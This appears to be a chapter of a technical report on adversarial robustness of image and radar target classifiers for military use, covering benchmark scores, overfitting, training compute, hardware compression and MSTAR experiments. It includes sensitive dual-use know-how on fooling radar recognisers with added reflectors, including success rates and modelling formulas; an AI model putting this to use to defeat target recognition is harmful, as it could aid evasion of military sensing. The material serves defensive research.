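The amount of accuracy that networks lose through adversarial training has to be measured, because theory does not determine it. Armed forces do not release most of their imagery, so the best measurements come from public collections of ordinary photographs. The main ones are CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests networks on both collections with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

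### What the leading networks score

Papers on robust networks rarely mention how well an ordinary network does on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) ranks first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the newest entry in RobustBench dates from 2024, and some published results are not in Bunzel's list. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher scores on ImageNet. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports robustness almost equal to that of the CIFAR-10 leader, with better clean accuracy.

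| Benchmark and budget | Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best ordinary network | 2020 | 99.5% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer trained with generated images | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best ordinary network | 2022 | 91.0% | not reported |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
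| ImageNet, 4/255 | Billion-weight network trained on web images | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The RobustBench leaders are 6 and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinarily trained networks, but this gap overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training because the networks also differ in design and training data. For architectures where Bunzel could find the score of an ordinarily trained version, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about 10 points for one family of ImageNet networks.

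Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally serious. The CIFAR-10 leader then makes fewer errors than the best ordinary network only if more than 7% of images are under attack. The threshold is 16% for the ImageNet leader and 9% for the network of Wang and colleagues. Surveillance footage will seldom contain that many attacked images, but an enemy will attack the images that matter most to him, so the errors will not be equally serious.

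Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. The Swin-L network scored 59.6% under AutoAttack in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Apparently the same network scored 62.3% on a random 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). That difference is as large as the improvement that put Amini and colleagues in first place. Their method freezes an adversarially trained network and replaces any internal value close to the average with the average itself. The gradient is zero wherever values are replaced, so some of the gain could be gradient masking, although AutoAttack's gradient-free component makes a large false gain unlikely. AutoAttack also isn't the strongest attack available. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an attack by Guo and colleagues was more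 effective on 16 of 20 defended networks.

Wang and colleagues made a much larger advance by using more data. They trained on about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web, teaching the network to match each attacked picture to its caption. In their smaller experiments, moving from a large network to a very large one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points when both trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, but by 2.2 points when both trained on a collection of 13 million. A military developer with a few thousand pictures is therefore unlikely to gain much from a bigger network alone.

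More data may not close the gap completely. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to many training runs, relating robustness to the size of the network and the dataset. They used these to plan a network that reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated pictures. The curves level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small test, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show. If about 90% is the achievable maximum, a robust accuracy of 75% is only about 15 points below it.

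### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse on new images if training continues for a long time, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least do not get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test images during training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the hundredth pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduces the size of the weight updates. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still going down.

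Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, which they called robust overfitting. It occurred on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than the ten in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. On ImageNet it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, though the final figure fluctuated a good deal.

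The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when it performed best. This alone matched most of the improvement that researchers thought they had made since 2017. For example, Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for a new training method that balances clean and robust errors, but the original method of Mądry and colleagues reached 56.8% once Rice and colleagues stopped it early. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, covering parts of the training pictures, and blending pairs of pictures, but none of these beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do better, but only at certain points in training, because robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

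Early stopping requires developers to hold back some labelled images and attack them regularly during training to find the right moment to stop. Rice and colleagues chose the peak on the test images themselves, which slightly overstates the result. Holding back 1,000 images hardly matters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 for training, but a developer with 300 images of a vehicle would have to choose between a smaller training set and a poor estimate of when to stop.

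Generated pictures have since proved a stronger remedy. Wu and colleagues used 50 million of them, made by a diffusion model, a program that produces new pictures resembling those it learned from. They varied the share of generated pictures in training and kept everything else the same:

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
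| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, which fits the view of Raghunathan and colleagues that much of the trade-off comes from having too few images. Wu and colleagues didn't need early stopping and kept the final network. An army might not be able to reproduce these results. Bartoldson and colleagues found that poorer generators give less robustness, and a generator trained on only a few hundred infrared pictures of a tank is likely to be poor.

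There is also a theoretical reason to think overfitting is avoidable. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large enough networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, provided the classes are well separated and the data are good. Their proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training will find one.

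### Why robustness to one attack can fail against another

The budgets in the tables above limit how much each pixel may change. An attacker could instead change a few pixels a lot or rotate the picture slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resisting one kind of attack can rule out resisting another. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which tiny changes everywhere can reverse a vehicle's thousands of weak features but not its one strong feature, such as a gun barrel.

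An attacker who may instead change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the barrel feature, from +1 to −1, but cannot then change any others. (If there are 7,744 weak features, reversing them all would take a total change of about 528.) A tank whose weak features have been reversed and a truck whose barrel feature has been reversed both have the barrel feature of a tank and the weak features of a truck, so no statistical test could tell them apart. Any classifier that gets more of these tanks right must get more of the trucks wrong. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than chance.

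Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small shifts and rotations, which can move the strong feature to a position the classifier doesn't check. They caution that real images are much more complicated than this problem, so they also tested trained networks.

Tramèr and Boneh made one adversarial example per type of attack for each training image, then trained either on all of these examples or only on the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, networks trained on the most damaging examples usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on a single attack. The worst case was digits with three types of attack, where accuracy was only 52%, although separate networks could already resist each of the three. The combined network had learned to mask its gradients against two of them, so it looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh used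 attacks that need no gradients. Even their accuracy figures may be too high, because *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that they do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, which could have lowered the accuracy further.

Tramèr and Boneh found that an attack that combined small pixel changes with a small rotation did more damage than either alone, so training against each separately does not cover the combination.

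Larger networks and datasets seem to help here too. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against small changes to every pixel, then tested it on two kinds of attack absent from training. One limits the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares, to 2. The other limits the total size of all changes to 75, enough to turn 25 pixels of a colour picture from black to white. Their comparison includes a strong earlier network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), made more robust by small changes to the architecture and training.

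| Attack on ImageNet pictures | Singh and colleagues' network | Wang and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel (used in training) | 59.4% | 71.0% |
| Limited Euclidean length (unseen) | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| Limited sum of changes (unseen) | 33.8% | 46.7% |

Robustness carried over almost fully to one unseen attack but only partly to the other. The more damaging attack concentrates its changes on a few pixels, so of the two, it more closely resembles a patch.

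Networks do worse when tested against a broader range of attacks. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below the average across attack types. That figure comes from one researcher's new tool, but a gap that wide would matter to any defender whose enemy chooses the attack.

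In 2025 Dai and colleagues trained a network on new attacks as they appeared, using a penalty on its outputs to help it stay resistant to old ones. According to Talluri, this improved the network's retention of that resistance but guaranteed nothing against attacks it had not been trained on. The method might still suit a long war in which an army keeps capturing examples of the enemy's patterns.

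Robust networks can also fail on images that are not altered photographs. Reznik and colleagues searched an image generator for pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave different labels, using eight classes that included military planes, container ships and garbage trucks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used in the search agreed with them about half the time, mostly because one network in each disagreeing pair had to be wrong. The results from 17 other robust networks, which had no part in the search, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Resistance to small pixel changes evidently does not make a network classify objects the way people do.

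### Training when the two gradients conflict

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, attribute part of the trade-off to how training combines two goals. Each batch of images yields a clean gradient $g_c$, used to reduce the loss on unaltered images, and an adversarial gradient $g_a$, used to reduce the loss on attacked images. Many methods follow a fixed weighted average of the two. When the gradients point in very different directions, they partly cancel, and training can get stuck with model weights that serve neither goal well.

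Conflict-aware training changes the mix at every step. It measures $\phi$, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $\phi$ exceeds a chosen target $\gamma$, such as 0.8, the method follows the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it uses

$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|\left(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}-\phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\right)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,g_c,$$

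which adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between $g_*$ and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. For gradients of equal length and a target of 0.8, the clean gradient gets a weight of 0.65 when the angle is 60 degrees and 1.33 when it is 90 degrees. The method does not rescue every case. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the formula gives zero, just as an equal average does when their lengths match.

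With a small network on CIFAR-10, the reported clean accuracy was 86.6%, up from 82.4% with an equal average of the two losses. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 rose from 47.0% to 74.4%, and under AutoPGD, a stronger version, from 40.0% to 63.0%. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

The robust accuracy figures look too high. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range, reduced accuracy under PGD only from 74.4% to 70.3%, while AutoPGD at that budget reduced it to 44.6%. PGD clearly missed many adversarial examples, which suggests gradient masking. Under the FAB attack, the conflict-aware network did worse than the baseline at every budget above 8/255. The baseline was also weak: Rice and colleagues got 56.8% under PGD from ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, though not with an identical setup. The 4-point gain in clean accuracy is more believable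 because it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack, but giving more weight to unaltered images would also raise clean accuracy. A defence-aware attack on the finished network would show how much of the robustness is real.

### From photographs to targets

The need for data, robust overfitting and weakness against unfamiliar attacks appeared across several datasets and network designs, so developers of target recognisers should expect the same problems. The percentages are much less likely to apply to their models.

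A vehicle several kilometres away may cover fewer pixels than a CIFAR-10 picture, even if the whole frame is much larger than an ImageNet one. At that size, a perturbation budget of 8/255 might make two vehicles hard to tell apart for people as well as models, an effect Bartoldson and colleagues found with small photographs. The highest achievable robust accuracy would then be below 100% and would depend on range.

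MSTAR has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but two models of tank are harder to tell apart than a frog and a truck, so CIFAR-100, with its finer classes, may be a better guide. With pictures of the same size and the same perturbation budget, the leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench reaches only 75.1% clean and 44.8% robust accuracy. Part of the drop from CIFAR-10 comes from having a tenth as many training pictures per class, which is also closer to the military situation. None of these benchmarks measures false alarms in an empty landscape, because every picture contains an object from one of the benchmark's classes.

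The attacks differ even more. A patch covering 5% of a 224 by 224 colour picture can change it by up to a hundred times the total allowed in the concentrated attack that reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network to 46.7%, so their result gives little assurance against patches. Even robustness to flat patches may not extend to a pattern painted over a whole vehicle. For radar, the relevant attack may be a piece of metal that adds a bright point to the echo, which no photographic benchmark includes.

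The benchmark attacker edits an image file and can tailor the change to that image. Someone painting a vehicle must choose one pattern before the enemy's sensor records anything, and the pattern must work outdoors. These constraints make the painter's task harder than the benchmark attacker's, but the freedom to make large changes makes it easier. The benchmark scores don't show which effect is larger.

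## The computing cost of adversarial training

The robust networks that lead the image benchmarks needed far more computing to train than ordinary networks do. Most of that computing went into the inner attack, which runs again on every batch. The burden on an armed force depends on the size of its networks and the number of its images, both of which are often small for target recognisers.

### Counting the passes

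An ordinary training step makes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss on a batch of images and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more pairs of passes before this, so an adversarial training step takes $K+1$ pairs. With $K=10$, that is eleven pairs instead of one.

The real ratio is somewhat lower. Bartoldson and colleagues put an ordinary backward pass at about two forward passes of compute, because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs. The attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so its backward passes take about half as much compute. If one forward pass is one unit, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and an adversarial step takes $2K+3$. For $K=10$ this is 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 units per step for their own training, or 9 times as much,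 because they use the loss of Zhang and colleagues, which also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

A whole training run then costs

$$C = (2K+3)\,F\,n\,E,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations in one forward pass on one image, $n$ is the number of images and $E$ is the number of times that training goes through them all.

Adversarial training of a radar classifier takes very little computation. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a small network that takes about 0.04 billion operations per image, and the standard MSTAR training set has 2,747 images. Training on these images for 100 epochs with 10-step PGD takes about $2.5\times10^{14}$ operations. The graphics processor that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used can do at most 91 trillion operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, the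 run would take about 28 seconds, compared with 4 for ordinary training.

The amount of computation rises quickly from there, partly because robust training often requires wider or deeper networks and longer schedules. ResNet-50, a common medium-sized network, needs a hundred times as many operations per image. Training it in the same way on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures would take that processor about two weeks. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ operations to train a network that reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would take the same processor over three years.

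### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training in 2019. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), it aims to imitate the repeated steps of PGD while using a single backward pass for each. That pass can deliver the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together, so the method uses both:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images.
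2. Make one forward and one backward pass.
3. Update the weights and the perturbation at the same time.
4. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, then move to the next batch and keep the perturbation.

Developers also divide the number of passes through the dataset by $m$, which brings the total computation back to about that of ordinary training. The drawback is that the network sees each batch many times in a row but returns to it less often, and its weights change between one attack step and the next.

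*PBCAT* applies this method to detectors with $m=8$, so a nominal schedule of 48 passes through 118,287 photographs becomes six passes with eight replays each. Training one detector took 44 hours on eight graphics processors. An earlier method that trained only against small pixel changes took 34 hours. Most of the difference came from choosing patch positions on the computer's main processor. Training with a full 10-step attack before every update would have taken roughly two weeks.

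Those 44 hours don't include the time spent pre-training the detector's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Other researchers had already trained it adversarially on ImageNet. *PBCAT* treats this pre-training as necessary for success. It leaves out YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, because YOLO's custom backbones have no robust versions available. An army that wanted a robust YOLO would have to do the ImageNet training itself.

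### Training with a single step

The other shortcut is to make the inner attack a single full-size step. This reduces the computation to 5 units per training step, less than a quarter of what ten steps require. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network three times with each of more than twenty methods, under identical settings. The table gives the average robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs.

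| Training method | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-10: robust | Tiny-ImageNet: time | Tiny-ImageNet: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 117 min | 50.5% | 476 min | 19.8% |
| Free | 33 min | 44.3% | 138 min | 13.5% |
| Single step | 33 min | 37.3% | 135 min | 14.9% |
| Single step, random start | 32 min | 43.1% | 135 min | 16.3% |
| LIET (single step) | 43 min | 50.0% | 191 min | 19.9% |

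LIET, which removes information about the label from the training attack, matches PGD in well under half the time. Pan and Yao helped devise it, so an independent comparison would be useful. Other methods in the benchmark save less than their descriptions suggest. One that penalises mismatched gradients took ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD. Another, which reuses perturbations from earlier in training, needed four times as much memory.

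The averages can also hide failed runs. A method called ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two good runs and one that lost almost all robustness. The same runs averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD, so a developer who tested only with PGD could have missed the problem.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy gradually over many passes through the data, but single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses nearly all of its robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with the plain single-step method and saved it at short intervals. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, and most of the drop happened within 75 batches.

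The usual training record did not reveal the collapse. In the 100 batches around it, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the network kept resisting the single-step attack. It was no longer robust, but it had learned to make that attack ineffective. Before the collapse, the attack changed the pixels in nearly the same direction as PGD, with a cosine of 0.82 between the two. Afterwards the cosine was zero, and the network was in effect training on clean images. Testing with a three-step attack did not reveal the collapse either, since accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while 10-step PGD defeated the network.

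Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan found that moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness, so reducing the loss would hardly push the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network has learned to react to a hidden mark. Here, the network reacts to the attack's own pattern. Both accounts could be right, since one concerns the weights and the other concerns what the network has learned.

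*SORA* (2026) surveys remedies that include adding random noise before the attack step and adapting the step's size. Pan monitors accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best. Half the runs of his base method collapsed without this safeguard. None of the four runs with it did, but Pan calculates that so small a sample is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The outcome is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a limit of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a limit of 10 triggered the reset one pass too late and left accuracy at 7.9%. The method with the safeguard took about an hour, compared with two hours for PGD.

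Saving an hour may be worthwhile for a laboratory that trains hundreds of networks. But if PGD can train a radar classifier in about a minute, single-step training saves too little time to justify the risk of undetected failure.

### A weaker attack for training than for testing

Developers can also use a multi-step attack with a simpler search. Peng and colleagues attack radar images by adding up to three simulated bright points and adjusting their position, strength and shape. For testing, they run up to 90 iterations on 100 candidates, for a maximum of 9,000 candidate updates per image. For training, they run 20 iterations on one candidate, up to 450 times fewer updates. They chose the smaller search because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and training with it still made the network much more resistant to the full attack.

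But training with the full attack could have been done overnight. By the cost formula, using it throughout 100 passes over MSTAR would take about six hours on the processor above, plus the time needed to simulate the echoes. The run would show whether the stronger training attack makes the model more robust.

Some evidence from text models suggests that adversarial training is wasted if the training attack is too weak. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses data from Howe and colleagues on adversarially trained spam classifiers of several sizes, and compares how much computing it took to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%. No classifier reached that target when trained against a weaker attack that uses random tokens.

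### What more computing buys

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss of their CIFAR-10 networks to a formula with three terms:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is a floor that adding weights or images cannot lower. Poorer generated images raise the floor and make additional images less useful. With good images, the best way to use ten times as much computing is to make the network about 3 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the poorest image generator, it is better to make the network more than 5 times as large and not quite double the data.

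Gains in robust accuracy shrink steeply as computing increases. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, at about 90% robust accuracy, would take $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is up to a billion times the computing they used to reach 74%. An extrapolation that large could be badly wrong, but its direction agrees with *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), in which Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading methods exactly.

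In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a tenfold increase in network size cut attack success by 13.4% on average across 36 vision networks, while a tenfold increase in data cut it by only 3.2%. However, the attacks were mostly random noise, masks and changes of style, and the smallest dataset had 1.2 million images. The results may not hold for an enemy who optimises his attack against a recogniser trained on a few thousand pictures.

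According to the fitted formula, developers can halve the size of the network and keep the same loss by using about 10% more computing in training, provided they have more images. This is directly useful for drones and missiles because the ground station does the extra computing once, and the aircraft carries the smaller network.

### Running the network on a small platform

Adversarial training doesn't make a network of a given size slower to run, but developers choose larger networks to make the training work, and these take more computing to run. Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore compressed three adversarially trained radar classifiers for use on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for one task.

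Their program removes channels, the parallel filters within each layer, starting with those that save the most time for the least importance to the network's output. It attacks the network again after every removal and stops once robust accuracy has dropped by more than a twentieth of its starting value. Ten more passes of adversarial training repair some of the damage, and rounding most of the numbers to 8 bits shrinks the network further. The results on MSTAR, with robustness measured by 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, were:

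| Network and hardware | Clean | Robust | Size | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, original, graphics processor | 97.6% | 75.7% | 1.96 MB | 2.82 ms | 197 mJ |
| Attn-CNN, compressed, graphics processor | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.54 MB | 0.49 ms | 28 mJ |
| Attn-CNN, compressed, FPGA | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.54 MB | 0.44 ms | 12 mJ |
| AlexNet, original, graphics processor | 92.3% | 75.4% | 228 MB | 1.08 ms | 170 mJ |
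| AlexNet, compressed, graphics processor | 92.4% | 73.1% | 12.5 MB | 0.40 ms | 32 mJ |
| AlexNet, compressed, FPGA | 92.4% | 73.1% | 12.5 MB | 0.22 ms | 6 mJ |
| Two-Stream, original, graphics processor | 94.8% | 83.8% | 1.01 MB | 0.95 ms | 68 mJ |
| Two-Stream, compressed, graphics processor | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.18 MB | 0.37 ms | 16 mJ |
| Two-Stream, compressed, FPGA | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.18 MB | 0.29 ms | 7 mJ |

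Wickramasinghe and colleagues report speeds up to 68 times higher and energy use up to 170 times lower on a second dataset, of ship images, but those figures compare a compressed network on the FPGA with an uncompressed one on a server's main processor. When the same compressed network runs on a graphics processor, the FPGA is at most 2.4 times as fast on either dataset, though it uses a half to a fifth of the energy. On a smaller board, comparable to satellite chips, the compressed Attn-CNN took 5 milliseconds per image, down from 17. A more heavily compressed version took 3.3 milliseconds, but its robust accuracy was only 70.8%.

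Compression therefore reduces robustness by one to five points, at least under PGD. Rounding can cause gradient masking, so a test with AutoAttack would make the figures more convincing. The figures also cover only the classification of pictures that already contain one vehicle. Searching a whole radar scene for vehicles takes additional computing.

### Retraining, and which runs out first

A recogniser needs retraining when the enemy fields a new vehicle or pattern, but the computing required is modest. Eight graphics processors could repeat the 44-hour *PBCAT* run three times a week, and a radar classifier would be ready in minutes. More of the work comes after training, when engineers have to attack the new network, compress it and test it on every platform that carries it. With the method of Wickramasinghe and colleagues, changing the number of channels also requires generating a new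 circuit for the FPGA.

Getting the images is much harder, since an army can seldom photograph an enemy vehicle systematically. MSTAR has between 232 and 299 training pictures of each vehicle, taken from all around it, and an eleventh type would need about as many. Similarly, developers can't train against a new kind of attack until they know enough to simulate it.

Data is therefore probably a tighter limit than computing for a defence ministry. The scaling formula supports this, because if $D$ cannot grow, a larger network reduces only the first term of the loss. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on 500 ship images in five classes, and the best reached 54.5% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy. They attribute these results to the difficulty of the dataset, including severe class imbalance, which a faster processor would not correct. Computing could become the limit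 if a ministry wanted to train a general-purpose backbone on hundreds of millions of images, or to generate images on that scale.

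## Laboratory tests on radar target classifiers

Public research on radar target classifiers depends heavily on MSTAR, a dataset that the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It contains images of real military vehicles, whereas most experiments with cameras use cars or pedestrians. An airborne radar imaged two types of tank, four types of lighter armoured vehicle, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer from all sides, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

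### What a high score on MSTAR means

The standard MSTAR test is easy. Researchers train a classifier on 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and test it on 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees. Peng and colleagues list serial numbers showing that each class consists of one individual vehicle, the same one in training and testing. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2026) add in *SAIPAS* that all images of a class show the same physical scene, so the ground around the vehicle does not change either.

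Peng and colleagues trained eight ordinary networks, which scored between 96% and 98% on the standard MSTAR split. Such a score means the network can recognise one particular T-72, parked in one particular place, from an angle two degrees lower than in training. It could still fail on a T-72 with different fittings, or on the same tank in another field. MSTAR also has harder splits, with larger changes of angle and different versions of a few vehicles, but the main defence experiments used the standard one.

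### What an attacker can add to the scene

The bright points in a radar image, the scatterers, come from particular parts of a vehicle. Where three flat surfaces meet at right angles, for example, they send the pulse straight back to the radar, while a tilted plate sends most of it elsewhere. A standard formula describes the echo of a single scatterer. Without a minor correction for viewing direction, it is

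$$E(f,\phi)=A\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{j4\pi f}{c}\,(x\cos\phi+y\sin\phi)\right)\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}\,L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)\right).$$

Here $f$ is the radar frequency, $f_c$ the centre of its band, $\phi$ the viewing direction, $c$ the speed of light and $j$ the imaginary unit. The scatterer has a strength $A$, a position $(x, y)$, a length $L$ and an orientation $\bar\phi$. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the scatterer's shape and is 1 for a corner formed by three plates and 0 for a sphere.

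The echoes of several scatterers add up, and the processing that turns echoes into an image is linear, so the image of a vehicle with an extra reflector is roughly the image of the vehicle plus the image of the reflector. An attacker can therefore use gradients to search for the reflector's best position and strength, much as PGD searches for the best change to each pixel.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, explain why reflectors are a more realistic threat than pixel edits. The radar forms its images internally, so an enemy would have to break into the system to edit pixels, whereas anyone who controls the vehicle can attach metal to it. They also require every reflector to be on the vehicle, so that it travels with the vehicle. A reflector in the radar shadow behind the vehicle would return almost nothing because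 the pulse barely reaches that area, and the shadow moves whenever the aircraft does.

Peng and colleagues did not impose this rule, so their simulated bright points could lie on the vehicle, in its shadow or on the ground nearby. One point fooled the eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, two points 77.1% and three points 87.2%. Some of these attacks put points in the shadow, and Lemeire and colleagues object that a real reflector might not work there. Real attacks may therefore succeed less often.

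The simulated reflectors were much harder to remove than pixel changes. Peng and colleagues passed attacked images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter cut the success rate of an attack using three reflectors from 87.2% to 62.7%. It cut the success rate of PGD, a pixel attack with a similar average change per pixel, from 53.8% to 7.6%. An attacker who knew about the filter could do better with either method. Even so, the pixel attack that most radar defences train against is hard to carry out and easy to disrupt.

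### Training on one attack and facing another

Peng and colleagues then trained three versions of a small radar network, one on ordinary images, one on images with adversarial scatterers, and one on PGD images with a budget of 4/255. They tested each version against both attacks.

| Test | Ordinary training | Scatterer training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
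| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Each kind of training protected against its own attack and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. PGD training gave almost no protection against scatterers, and scatterer training left the network considerably more vulnerable to PGD than ordinary training did. The networks had overfitted to the type of attack used in training.

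PGD changes every pixel by at most 4/255, while three scatterers put nearly all their energy into about 96 of the 7,744 pixels. Each scatterer may be as bright as the brightest point on the vehicle, a change up to 64 times larger than PGD allows. The result fits Tramèr and Boneh's argument that resisting one kind of attack can rule out resisting another. A radar network that gives little weight to faint pixels, which PGD alters, has to rely on bright points, which reflectors imitate, and the reverse also holds. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their comparison covers only one network design.

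When an attack succeeded, adversarial training also lowered the network's confidence in the wrong label. With three scatterers, that confidence averaged 91% after ordinary training, 85% after PGD training and 81% after scatterer training. An operator who ignored answers below 90% confidence would reject some of these errors, but 81% confidence in a wrong label still gives little warning.

Peng and colleagues do not state whether they computed the attacks separately for each defended network, but the figures are strong evidence that they did. Under PGD, the scatterer-trained network had 13.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 41.9%, and PGD images made for the ordinary network would be unlikely to harm a different network more. In a separate test with a smaller budget, PGD images made for one network fooled another only about 1% of the time. The 46.3% under three scatterers is therefore probably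 accuracy under a defence-aware attack, which makes it more informative than many higher scores in this field.

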